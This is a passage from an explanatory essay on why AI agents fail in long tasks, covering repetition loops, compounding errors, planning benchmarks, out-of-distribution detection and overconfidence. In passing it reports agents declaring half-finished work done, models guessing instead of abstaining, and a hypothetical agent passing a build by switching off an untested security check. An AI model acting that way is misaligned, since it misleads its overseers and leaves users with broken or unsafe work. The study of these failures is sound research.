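Closed loops tend to end in text that the model finds easy to continue, because such text is hard to leave. Suppose a loop that is producing varied text has a 1 percent chance in each round of slipping into a repetitive form, and a 0.1 percent chance of getting out again. In the long run, it will spend

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) = 91 percent

of its rounds in the repetitive form. This is the two-state model of errors and recovery again, with repetition as the error. The repetitive text can dominate the run even if it was very rare in the training data.

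Wang and colleagues measured this narrowing with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns the text a high probability. Perplexity fell from round to round, and the ten candidate paraphrases became more alike. Perplexity also fell when Llama3-8B scored paraphrases that other models had written. Wang and colleagues conclude that several models tend toward the same sort of text. Some of the drop may have a simpler explanation. The scoring model was given the previous paraphrase first, and a near copy of that paraphrase is easy to predict.

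Surprise depends on how probable the next words are in the current context, not on how common that context is. A page that repeats one sentence forty times is strange, but after the first few repetitions anyone can guess the next line. GPT-2's repeated sentence about a naval blockade was also strange but predictable. The reverse can also happen, since the two versions of the filibuster sentence are ordinary English that could appear in a newspaper. So we can't use low surprise to tell whether a loop is inside or outside the training distribution.

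It can't show that the run is useful either. If the build agent wrote "still upgrading the library" at every step, its next note would be very easy to predict, but the software would still not build. In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) instead propose measuring how much each message helps to predict the reply. They acknowledge that a system can do well on this measure while working on the wrong task, and they have not yet tested whether the measure can warn of failures.

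### Do tool results keep agents out of attractors?

Agents aren't closed loops. The build agent, for example, receives compiler logs, which have no tendency toward agreement or spiritual themes. This is a good reason not to expect the kind of drift that produced 2,725 spiral emojis to occur during a software repair. It also means that we can't use the experiments on paraphrases and conversations to estimate how often agents get stuck.

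Having a task is not enough to prevent the bliss state, though. Anthropic also found it in automated safety tests that gave the model a task or a role, where it appeared within 50 turns in about 13 percent of interactions. In one of them, Claude Opus 4 clearly drifted from its goal, starting with plans for a criminal network on the darknet and ending with short verses about a "gateless gate". But it was exchanging messages with an auditor, whose words are much easier to absorb into a shared mood than a compiler's error message.

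Conversations with people provide similar but weaker evidence. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from conversations with 19 people who had come to harm. The share of undesirable content so far was the best predictor of undesirable content in the next reply, with an odds ratio of 4.7, where 1 would mean no connection. The length of the conversation was barely predictive, with an odds ratio of 1.04. This is consistent with conversations getting stuck in a bad state, but a user who keeps steering toward the same subject would produce the same results.

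Tool results help only if they contain something the agent's own text does not. An agent that runs the same failing build twenty times gets the same log twenty times, and the later copies add almost nothing. Some agents in Vending-Bench fell into "meltdown" loops even though they had tools. An agent can also spend long stretches planning without calling a tool. Some harnesses also use compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary. Repeated compaction is close to repeated paraphrasing, except that new material has usually arrived between summaries.

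In the linear model, the distance depends heavily on how often useful evidence arrives. Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.1 while the agent works from its own notes, and that an informative log halves the distance. The distance will eventually swing between 1 and 2 if such a log arrives every 10 steps, but between 5 and 10 if one arrives only every 50. The build agent decides when to open the log that names the faulty setting, and it has little reason to look as long as it believes its note about the library.

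## Planning ahead in a very large space of actions

Instead of opening the log, the build agent could read another file, search the code, change a setting or run a test. If it has 20 plausible actions at each step, there are 400 possible sequences of two steps and about 10 trillion (20¹⁰ ≈ 10¹³) of ten. A training set with a billion different ten-step runs would contain at most one in 10,000 of the ten-step sequences. Premise 4 relies on this kind of count. Training can't cover the space of possible action sequences, so almost every long run is new.

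### Sequences and situations

The dimension of a space is the number of values needed to specify a point in it. A place on a map takes two. A ten-step run takes ten, one for each action, and a working agent's context takes many thousands, one for each token. Each added dimension multiplies the number of possible points, so developers soon can't collect enough examples to fill the space.

But a new sequence of actions isn't necessarily a new problem. If the build agent has ten files to read, it can read them in 3.6 million different orders and end up with the same information. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle researchers often use to test planning, also has far more possible sequences than distinct situations. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With eight disks, the shortest solution takes 255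 moves. A player has at most three legal moves at any point, so there are up to 3²⁵⁵ sequences of that length, a number with 122 digits. But the disks have only 3⁸ = 6,561 legal arrangements, and a table with one good move for each would solve the puzzle from any arrangement.

A language model has to learn this shortcut because its policy reads the whole context, not just the current position. It must give the same next move after two different histories that lead to the same position. In the running-sum experiment, the models that answered without thinking had not fully learned this, since old mistakes in the history made their next addition less accurate.

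### Outside the training data

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) examines the common assumption that a model is reliable between the examples it has seen and unreliable beyond them. It uses a standard geometric definition, in which a model interpolates if a new point lies inside the convex hull of the training points and extrapolates if the point lies outside. The convex hull is the shape that a tight elastic skin around the training points would enclose.

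In a space with many dimensions, nearly every new point lies outside. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the reason, which is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its boundary. In a ball with 100 dimensions, 99.4 percent of the volume is in the outermost 5 percent of the radius. A new point is therefore almost always extreme in some direction in which no training point goes as far. For points spread evenly through a ball with a large number of dimensions d, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that puts the number of training points needed to enclose new ones at about

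2^(d/2) / d

This is 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and about 6 × 10²⁷ for 200.

Photographs show a similar pattern. The researchers used a trained network that describes each image with 512 numbers. When they kept only 10 of these numbers, 90 percent of the test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, lay inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26 percent with 20 numbers and to 1 percent with 30.

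The dimension that matters is that of the hull, which can be high even if real images vary in only a few ways, because those variations can be curved. For example, a wire has one dimension, but if it twists through 100 dimensions, its hull has 100.

A model can still be right outside the hull. Image classifiers do very well on test images that lie there, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that extrapolation in this sense doesn't indicate poor performance. For example, if a shop sells 100 products, someone who has worked out the prices from 100 suitably varied receipts can price any basket, including one far larger than any on the receipts. This works because the total follows the same simple rule outside the hull as inside it.

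But the test images were new points from the same distribution as the training images, whereas the build agent's fifty steps of work on the wrong library may come from a different one. Distance from the hull may matter too. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that image classifiers have to extrapolate even with 64 dimensions, but describes the extent as "significant yet limited". Almost every context is outside the hull, including nearly all of those that models handle well, so being outside it can't be what causes the errors, and the geometry can't establish premise 2.

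### Success may need few dimensions

*Epicycles All The Way Down* (Krishnan, 2025) quotes an answer from Anthropic's model Claude that "success is low-dimensional" and failure is high-dimensional, meaning that only a few of the many ways to attempt a task succeed. A chatbot's answer is not evidence, but the idea is easy to check in Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the player moves one block at a time until the towers match a target.

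In Blocksworld, ten blocks have nearly 59 million possible arrangements. Putting every block on the table and then building the target from the bottom up works for all of them, and no block has to move more than twice. A model that has learned this strategy doesn't need to have seen a particular arrangement before. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, read the reasoning of Google's Gemini models and found that they often used this strategy.

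An agent can also recombine skills it has learned. If it knows 50 routines of five steps each, such as reproducing a failure or undoing a change, it can chain four of them into 6.25 million different 20-step plans. The training data doesn't have to include any of these plans. Chen and colleagues describe work that plans with general schemas instead of concrete actions when there are too many actions to list. Recombination works only if each routine leaves things in the state the next one requires. The build agent can't use its routine for undoing a change if an earlier routine deleted the old version.

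Critics can use the same description to argue that if there are endless ways to fail, developers can't prepare an agent for each one, and that a strategy that omits most details will sometimes omit an important one.

### How quickly a forecast fails

An agent that plans also has to predict what its actions will do. Let e be the initial error of a prediction, as a share of the largest possible error, and suppose each step multiplies the error by g. After t steps the error is e·gᵗ, so it fills the whole scale after

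t = ln(1/e) / ln(g)

If an error starts at one millionth of the full scale and doubles at each step, it reaches the full scale in about 20 steps. Starting with a measurement a thousand times as precise delays this by only about 10 steps.

Measuring again is far more effective. If the system measures every five steps, with the same precision of one in a million, the error never exceeds 32 in a million, however long the run lasts. This is the strongest argument for replanning, because an agent that can see where it is every few steps doesn't need to predict step 200.

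Weather and colliding billiard balls amplify small errors this way, but much of a software repair doesn't. A setting is either right or wrong, so there is no tiny initial error to grow. The formula is therefore a good reason to distrust the build agent's forecast of the load on a busy server, but not its prediction of what one line of a script will do.

### Learned models of an environment

A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will respond to an action, so a system can use one to test a plan before carrying it out. Chen and colleagues describe MobileDreamer, which sketches what a phone's screen would look like after an action so that an agent can compare its options. LeCun's proposed redesign of AI also depends on a world model.

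To predict several steps ahead, a world model has to take its own predicted state as its next input. This causes the same self-induced shift that occurs when a language model continues its own text. By the formula pⁿ, a world model that predicts each step correctly 98 percent of the time gets all 50 steps of a forecast right only 36 percent of the time.

Chen and colleagues also cite a comparison of world models built on transformers, the network design behind most language models. These models could plan only about as far ahead as their memory reached. Over a long imagined route, small errors added up until the model showed an earlier place differently when the route returned to it. Another system, WALL-E, reduces such drift by learning rules from the real environment and adjusting its predictions to fit them.

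Searching for a good plan can make the errors worse, because a search tends to select plans that the world model rates too highly. Suppose one plan in 1,000 would work. The world model correctly predicts that this plan will work, but wrongly predicts the same for 1 percent of the others. A plan picked at random from the roughly 11 it predicts will work would succeed only about 9 percent of the time, even though the model is right about 99 percent of all plans. To escape compounding error, LeCun's redesign would therefore have to carry out a short part of each plan, look at the result and plan again, as well as add a world model.

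### Plans fixed in advance and plans revised on the way

A plan fixed in advance has to be right about everything that will happen. If the build agent writes 200 commands and runs them regardless of the results, a wrong guess at step 12 can make the remaining 188 useless. The agent only needs a sensible next step and a rough idea of the rest if it revises the plan after each result.

A task may not require agents to revise their plan at every step. Chen and colleagues cite a study of well-defined data tasks in which agents planned the whole task at the start and changed the plan only when something went wrong. These agents were as accurate as agents that reasoned afresh at every step, and they used between a third and a half of the tokens.

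Being able to revise a plan also doesn't help an agent that doesn't check the current situation. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 tasks, such as assigning hospital patients to suitable beds, and checked every action against a hidden set of exact rules. GPT-4o solved 78 percent of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance. When it acted step by step and could inspect the situation at any time, its best result was 40 percent.

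The step-by-step version was no harder in principle, because an agent could have made a full plan first and then carried it out. But across all the models, agents inspected the current situation before only 7 percent of their actions. An invalid action ended the run, so the agents could not learn from one. The models were also older and had not been trained in long reasoning, and newer models may inspect the situation more often.

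Models can also fail when they see the result of every move. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 play the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time. The software blocked illegal moves and showed the new position after each move. Both models began to fail on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, and they often looped. With eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position repeated what it had done there about 40 percent of the time. The researchers ran each test only once, but the results fit the earlier evidence that a model can copy its own history even when it needs to do something new.

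### Can language models plan?

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) introduced a set of planning tests that researchers still use. It takes puzzles such as Blocksworld from automated planning, where a program can check exactly whether a plan works. The language models of the time did poorly. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, 2024) argues that language models can't plan on their own but can suggest plans for a reliable external verifier to check.

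Results on disguised versions of the puzzles supported his view. These versions keep the rules of Blocksworld but replace the familiar names, which makes no difference to anyone who works from the rules. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that the best ordinary language model solved 62.5 percent of the standard problems but did very poorly on the disguised ones. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, solved 97.8 percent of the standard problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. These problems had only three to five blocks and needed at most 16 steps.

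Corrêa and colleagues used much harder problems, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. They wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains and did not let the models use tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best of three specialised planning programs solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

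Some of this success may come from memory. Gemini's reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, even in disguise. But in the four it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when they were disguised. The models did best where the same pattern of actions repeats, as we would expect if success needs few dimensions. They did worse than the planning programs in some other domains, including one about planetary rovers, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 tasks and the best program solved 34. The programs ran on a single processor core and typically needed only seconds, while the models needed large clusters of specialised chips.

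These results refute the claim that language models can't plan, at least for problems with exact rules and complete information. Kambhampati's advice about verifiers still holds, because Gemini 3.1 Pro found no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and a checking program had to sort the valid plans from the invalid ones. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested a system in which models translate a problem into a formal planning language. With this system, GPT-5.4 scored 100 percent on three of four sets of PlanBench problems and above 90 percent on the fourth, much higher than it scored alone. Gemini 3 Flash, however, averaged about 97 percent with or without the system.

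### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (June 2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy fell to nearly zero once a puzzle passed a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm didn't help, so at least part of the problem was carrying out the steps.

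Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were at fault. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river by boat, following rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the Apple team had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short. When he asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials, and by his own estimate the models had room to list the moves for 12 or 13 disks, well beyond the point where they failed.

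A replication supported one side on Tower of Hanoi and the other on River Crossing. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no answer was long. The model still failed at around eight disks. In River Crossing, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves lead to a solution.

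This last result counts against a simple reading of premise 4, since the larger puzzle was easier. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple similarly found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but not an 11-move River Crossing, even though the shorter puzzle has far fewer sequences to search. They suspect that the model had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats the number of available actions as only one of three limits on what a model can learn about a puzzle, along with how local the effect of each move is and how quickly solutions get longer.

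Long plans can fail even when a model has almost no choices to make. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) puts a player, a box and a goal in a straight corridor, where the only sensible plan is to keep walking in one direction. GPT-5 and two other reasoning models still got steadily worse when the solution took more than 25 moves. The researchers suggest that the models miscounted the squares. Miscounting would explain why GPT-5 could still produce a valid 1,729-step plan in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, where the problem names its objects and a model doesn't have to count spaces on a map. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) likewise finds that failures on a version of the Tower of Hanoi fit a build-up of small random errors better than a breakdown in reasoning.

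Newer models still have this weakness, but tools largely remove it. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 on an artificial task of adjustable depth. At a depth of 127, each model answered 3 of 100 questions correctly without tools. With tools, Sol answered 50 of 50 correctly and Opus 49 of 50. An agent that can write and run a program is therefore much better off than one that has to list every move itself.

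### Games without instructions

The puzzles so far have rules that the model can read. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that people can solve all of the games. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that the best AI model at the time of release scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July.

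*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives two scores for the same model. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. The foundation published both scores on the same day, so the difference comes from the software around the model.

The games are meant to be unfamiliar, and the results looked like good support for premise 4 in March but no longer did by September. But the games also suit an agent that learns by trial and error, because each move has a visible result, a lost game can be restarted, and nothing outside the game depends on the outcome.

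### When replanning comes too late

A large space of actions is a weak reason to expect failure if an agent can notice its mistakes in time and undo them, but many real tasks don't allow this. If the build agent sends a faulty update to every customer, it can make a new plan, but that plan has to deal with the damage already done.

Feedback can also arrive too late. If the agent's repair corrupts a report that the company produces only at the end of the month, the agent may revise its plan hundreds of times before then without learning of the damage. In the doubling example, a delay of 20 steps is enough for an error of one millionth of the scale to grow as large as the scale itself.

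If one context in a million makes an agent reveal a password, ordinary users will rarely encounter it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. Training that covers common situations well therefore does little to protect against attackers.

When a few rare outcomes account for most of the harm, a good record can be misleading. Krishnan gives the example of self-driving cars, whose developers have to work through unusual cases one after another. People learn to drive in about 50 hours, but by 2019 Waymo's cars had covered 20 million miles on real roads and 10 billion in simulation.

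Suppose an agent saves a company $10 in 9,999 runs out of 10,000 and costs it $200,000 in the other. On average, it loses the company about $10 per run. Yet a trial of 10,000 runs has a 37 percent chance of containing no loss. In that case, the company would conclude that the agent saves it money every time.

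## Whether a system can tell that it is on unfamiliar ground

Suppose an agent can't find a configuration file and reports that it is missing. The file's contents are a known unknown, because the agent has identified the information it lacks. If the agent instead mistakes a similar file in another folder for the right one and confidently edits it, the mistake is an unknown unknown. A person can respond to the report, but nobody knows to correct the edit.

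According to Premise 5, a system can't tell when its inputs fall outside its training distribution. If so, it will tend not to notice the mistakes it makes there, just as the build agent didn't notice that its belief about the library was wrong.

### Calibration, detection and abstention

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Of the repairs it gives a 70 percent chance of working, about 70 percent should work. Calibration is an average, usually over familiar cases, so it may not hold on unfamiliar ones. And an agent that succeeds at 35 percent of its tasks and gives every task a 35 percent chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help anyone pick out the failures.

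Detection means recognising that an input is unlike the training data. Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, such as when a system asks a question or says it is unsure. A system can do one without the other. The build agent, for example, might recognise that a log has a strange format and carry on regardless.

Unfamiliar situations aren't always dangerous either. The simulated car described earlier steered back on course when it met views it had not seen in training, and an alarm for unfamiliar views would have stopped it needlessly.

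### Why detection needs assumptions

A detector of unfamiliar inputs usually has to learn from familiar ones alone, because nobody can collect examples of everything else. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) counted detection as learnable if an algorithm gets ever closer to the best available detector as it sees more training examples, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. They proved that in several settings no algorithm can do this.

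Suppose every build log in a detector's training data comes from a Linux computer. Mac logs may be part of the agent's normal work but too rare to have appeared in the sample, or they may be foreign, and the agent has never learned to handle them. The training data look the same either way, so the detector must give the same verdict on a Mac log in both cases, and in one of them it will be wrong. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that detection can be impossible even if no input is ever both familiar and foreign, and they give this kind of ambiguity as the underlying reason.

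Detection can still work under some assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs. Suppose each one is more than some known distance from every familiar input. A detector can then accept any input within that distance of a training example and reject all others. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and with enough training examples it will accept nearly all familiar ones.

Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a positive result for familiar inputs that are spread continuously over a convex region. In that case, their method amounts to accepting only inputs inside the convex hull of the training examples. But in high dimensions nearly every new point lies outside the hull, so this detector would flag almost every new input as unfamiliar.

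*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the same work, concludes that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere, but that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. The build agent's context after step 12 is a much harder case, because its logs and commands look like those of a sound repair and the trouble starts with one false sentence. The paper's results are worst-case theorems, so they don't show how often a particular detector fails on a particular task.

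### When foreign data look more probable

A detector can fail badly if it relies on a model trained on familiar data and distrusts any input to which that model gives a low probability. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes an image model that was trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles but gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers. The model needed an average of 3.46 bits per colour value for new photographs of animals and vehicles but only 2.39 for the house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher probability. Each image has 3,072 values, so a typical house number got a probability density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as a typical new photograph of an animal or vehicle.

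Suppose a loaded coin lands heads 90 percent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails. But 100 heads comes up only once in about 38,000 attempts, because so many different sequences have roughly 90 heads. Seeing 100 heads is therefore a reason to suspect a different coin, even though no other sequence is more probable.

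Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, tested whether an input's probability was typical of the training data, and caught several of the difficult cases. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) improved on this. It argues that simple images can occupy regions of high density that are so thin that the model almost never generates anything there. Its detector also estimates the number of directions in which an image can vary, and it clearly outperformed probability alone.

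Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, think such repairs miss the real problem. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is foreign are proportional to

P(x | foreign) / P(x | familiar)

A model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator. In one of their tests, making that model worse made detection better.

Other detectors rely on a classifier's confidence, which can be high even when the input is unfamiliar. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an airplane a dog, because it has learned only what separates cats from dogs. When Li and colleagues set detectors to accept 95 percent of familiar images, those that relied on confidence missed more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar ones on average. Larger models trained on more data did better but still made such errors.

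Probability is a more useful signal for language models, at least for short texts. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) used the OLMo models, whose training data are public, and found that perplexity closely tracked how common a statement's word sequences were in those data. *AP-OOD* (2026) improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs in summarisation and translation by using information from individual tokens. Its example is a cooking recipe sent to a model trained to summarise news, which is easier to recognise than a repair that has gone wrong.

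A model's average surprise over a long text can be low even when it gets the one important token wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for models that copy strings of zeros and ones. If a model of a common type copies some endless string with complete confidence, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly, even though its average surprise at the correct answer approaches zero as they get longer. In the paper's experiments, the model had to copy a long row of zeros that ended in a single 1. If it gives that final 1 a probability of 1 percent, its surprise there is 4.6 nats, which adds less than 0.005 nats to the average over 1,000 tokens. Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, followed the predicted trend, though with a lot of noise. An average could hide a mistyped character in a long build script in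 the same way.

### Why models guess

A model may answer even when it has some sign that it doesn't know the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives one explanation for pretraining and another for what comes after it.

Pretraining teaches a model to give high probability to valid text, so we can test whether a statement is valid by checking whether the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice this test's error rate, less some correction terms that are often small. The test can't do well on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The argument assumes that the model is roughly calibrated, so good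 calibration doesn't prevent these errors.

A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75 percent sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra tests for honesty won't outweigh all the others. A coding benchmark that counts only working repairs has the same fault, because an agent earns nothing for reporting that it couldn't find the cause.

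Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Each answer looked certain by itself, and only their disagreement showed that the model was guessing.

### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others are out of date or leave out necessary information, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram. The researchers also made mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting the information that came before the question. A smaller language model judged whether each response abstained, and its judgments matched human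 labels 88 percent of the time.

Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost none on a set of medical questions with missing details. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Two models trained further to reason abstained 24 percent less, on average, than the versions without that training. They often invented the missing information, or expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer generally made this worse, although a carefully written instruction helped.

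These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are probably out of date. The gap between doubting and abstaining is more informative. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally register that a problem has no solution and still fail to decline it. The coding agents that noted a contradiction and carried on behaved similarly. In such cases premise 5 is too strong, since the system has a sign that something is wrong but doesn't act on it. Developers may be able to train it to do so.

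### Asking agents whether they will succeed

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models can predict whether their own coding attempts will succeed. Three models attempted 100 software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. For each attempt, separate agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success. One agent saw only the problem and the existing code. Others saw the run when it was 25, 50 or 75 percent complete, or the finished repair. Another saw the finished repair and was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate. All the estimating agents could read files but couldn't run the tests.

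| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Estimate 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Estimate after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Lowering every estimate would easily correct overconfidence, but a harness also needs estimates that distinguish runs that will fail from runs that will succeed, and these did so poorly. When one successful run and one failed run were compared at random, the agents that reviewed finished repairs gave the successful run the higher estimate only 51 to 58 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50 percent. The agents that had seen only the problem did slightly better, at 53 to 64 percent, despite having less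 information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer, but with only 100 tasks, this difference could be due to chance.

The agents became less confident during the runs, by about the same amount whether the run went on to succeed or fail. Claude's estimates fell slightly further in the runs that succeeded. A harness that stopped a run when the estimate dropped would have been about as likely to stop a successful run as a failing one.

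Looking for bugs made the estimates more realistic. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered them by about the same amount for good and bad repairs, so it didn't help tell the two apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad repairs, though this could again be chance. In one case, a one-line repair failed even though a reviewer gave it an 85 percent chance of working. The agent told to look for bugs found that another function would still leave out the new field, and gave the repair a 25 percent chance.

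Kaddour and colleagues report that Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) also found that every model they asked to predict its own success at coding tasks was overconfident. This is the best evidence that premise 5 holds for agents. But it covers only coding, the models date from around the end of 2025, and nobody had trained them to make these estimates.

### How rare false alarms have to be

An alarm that works well for single questions may be useless in a long run, because it gets a new chance to be wrong at every step. Let f be the chance of a false alarm at each step of a sound run, and suppose that false alarms are independent. The share of sound runs of n steps that the alarm interrupts is

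1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a 200-step repair, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per step interrupts about 87 percent of sound runs. To keep that share below 10 percent, the rate has to be about 0.05 percent, or one false alarm in 2,000 steps. The image detectors that accepted 95 percent of familiar inputs had a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, which would let only about one sound run in 28,000 finish without an interruption. If false alarms come in clusters, they interrupt fewer runs, so these figures are pessimistic.

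An alarm that rarely goes off can still be useful if the agent stays in trouble for long enough. If it has a 5 percent chance of going off at each step after the build agent writes its mistaken note, it will catch the mistake within 40 steps about 87 percent of the time. This assumes that the chances are independent. If the alarm works by asking the agent for its confidence, and the agent has believed its note since step 12, asking 40 times may be little better than asking once. And if the agent deletes the only copy of the source code, an alarm could help at only one step.

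The tolerable number of false alarms also depends on what they trigger. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per step, a sound repair sets off two on average. The company will soon switch the alarm off if each one wakes an engineer, but it can tolerate them if the harness only reruns the build, which takes a few minutes of computing.

### When the world reports the failure

The strongest reply to premise 5 is that an agent often doesn't need to detect that it is on unfamiliar ground. A failed build shows the build agent that something is wrong, even if the agent detects nothing unusual in its context. The failure doesn't identify the mistake, and the agent may still attribute the problem to the library, but it does show that the work isn't finished. The agents in the study by Kaddour and colleagues couldn't run the tests, so they didn't get this feedback.

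So premise 5 matters most when nothing in the environment signals a failure. A test catches only the failures it checks for. Chen and colleagues cite research finding that a substantial share of apparent successes on SWE-bench reflected weak tests or leaked training data. They also describe agents that declare half-finished work done, which nobody will notice unless something checks the missing half. The signal can also come late, as with the corrupted report that the company produces only at the end of the month.

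Some tasks never produce an error message. A chatbot that invents the dog's weight gets no error from the pharmacy label, and a scientific analysis can run without a fault and still reach a false conclusion. Even the build agent can make a mistake without getting an error. If it gets the software to build by switching off a security check that nobody tests, the log will show a successful build.

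## Training models on the situations they create themselves

If the build agent has practised on runs in which it blamed the wrong library, its context at step 60 is no longer unfamiliar. This is the strongest reply to premise 1. On-policy training uses trajectories that the model itself produced, while off-policy training uses trajectories from someone else, such as an engineer or a stronger model. Besides a record of its own mistakes, the agent needs to find out what it should have done. The available methods get that information from different sources and differ widely in the resources they require.

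### Asking an expert what to do next

DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues published in 2011, works in rounds. In the first round, an expert does the task and the learner trains on a record of the expert's actions. Then the learner does the task itself, and the expert notes the right action for every situation the learner reached. The learner retrains on all the old and new examples and does the task again. It runs into new kinds of problems, for which the expert provides more corrections.

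"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a bad turn drops the kart off the edge. A learner that only copied a human driver's laps didn't improve with more laps, because nearly all of them looked alike. DAgger added one lap of data per round, about 1,000 images. The kart almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the copying learner often got stuck against an obstacle because the expert always jumped well before reaching one. With DAgger, Mario got stuck in the early rounds too, so the training data soon included the expert's button presses for that situation.

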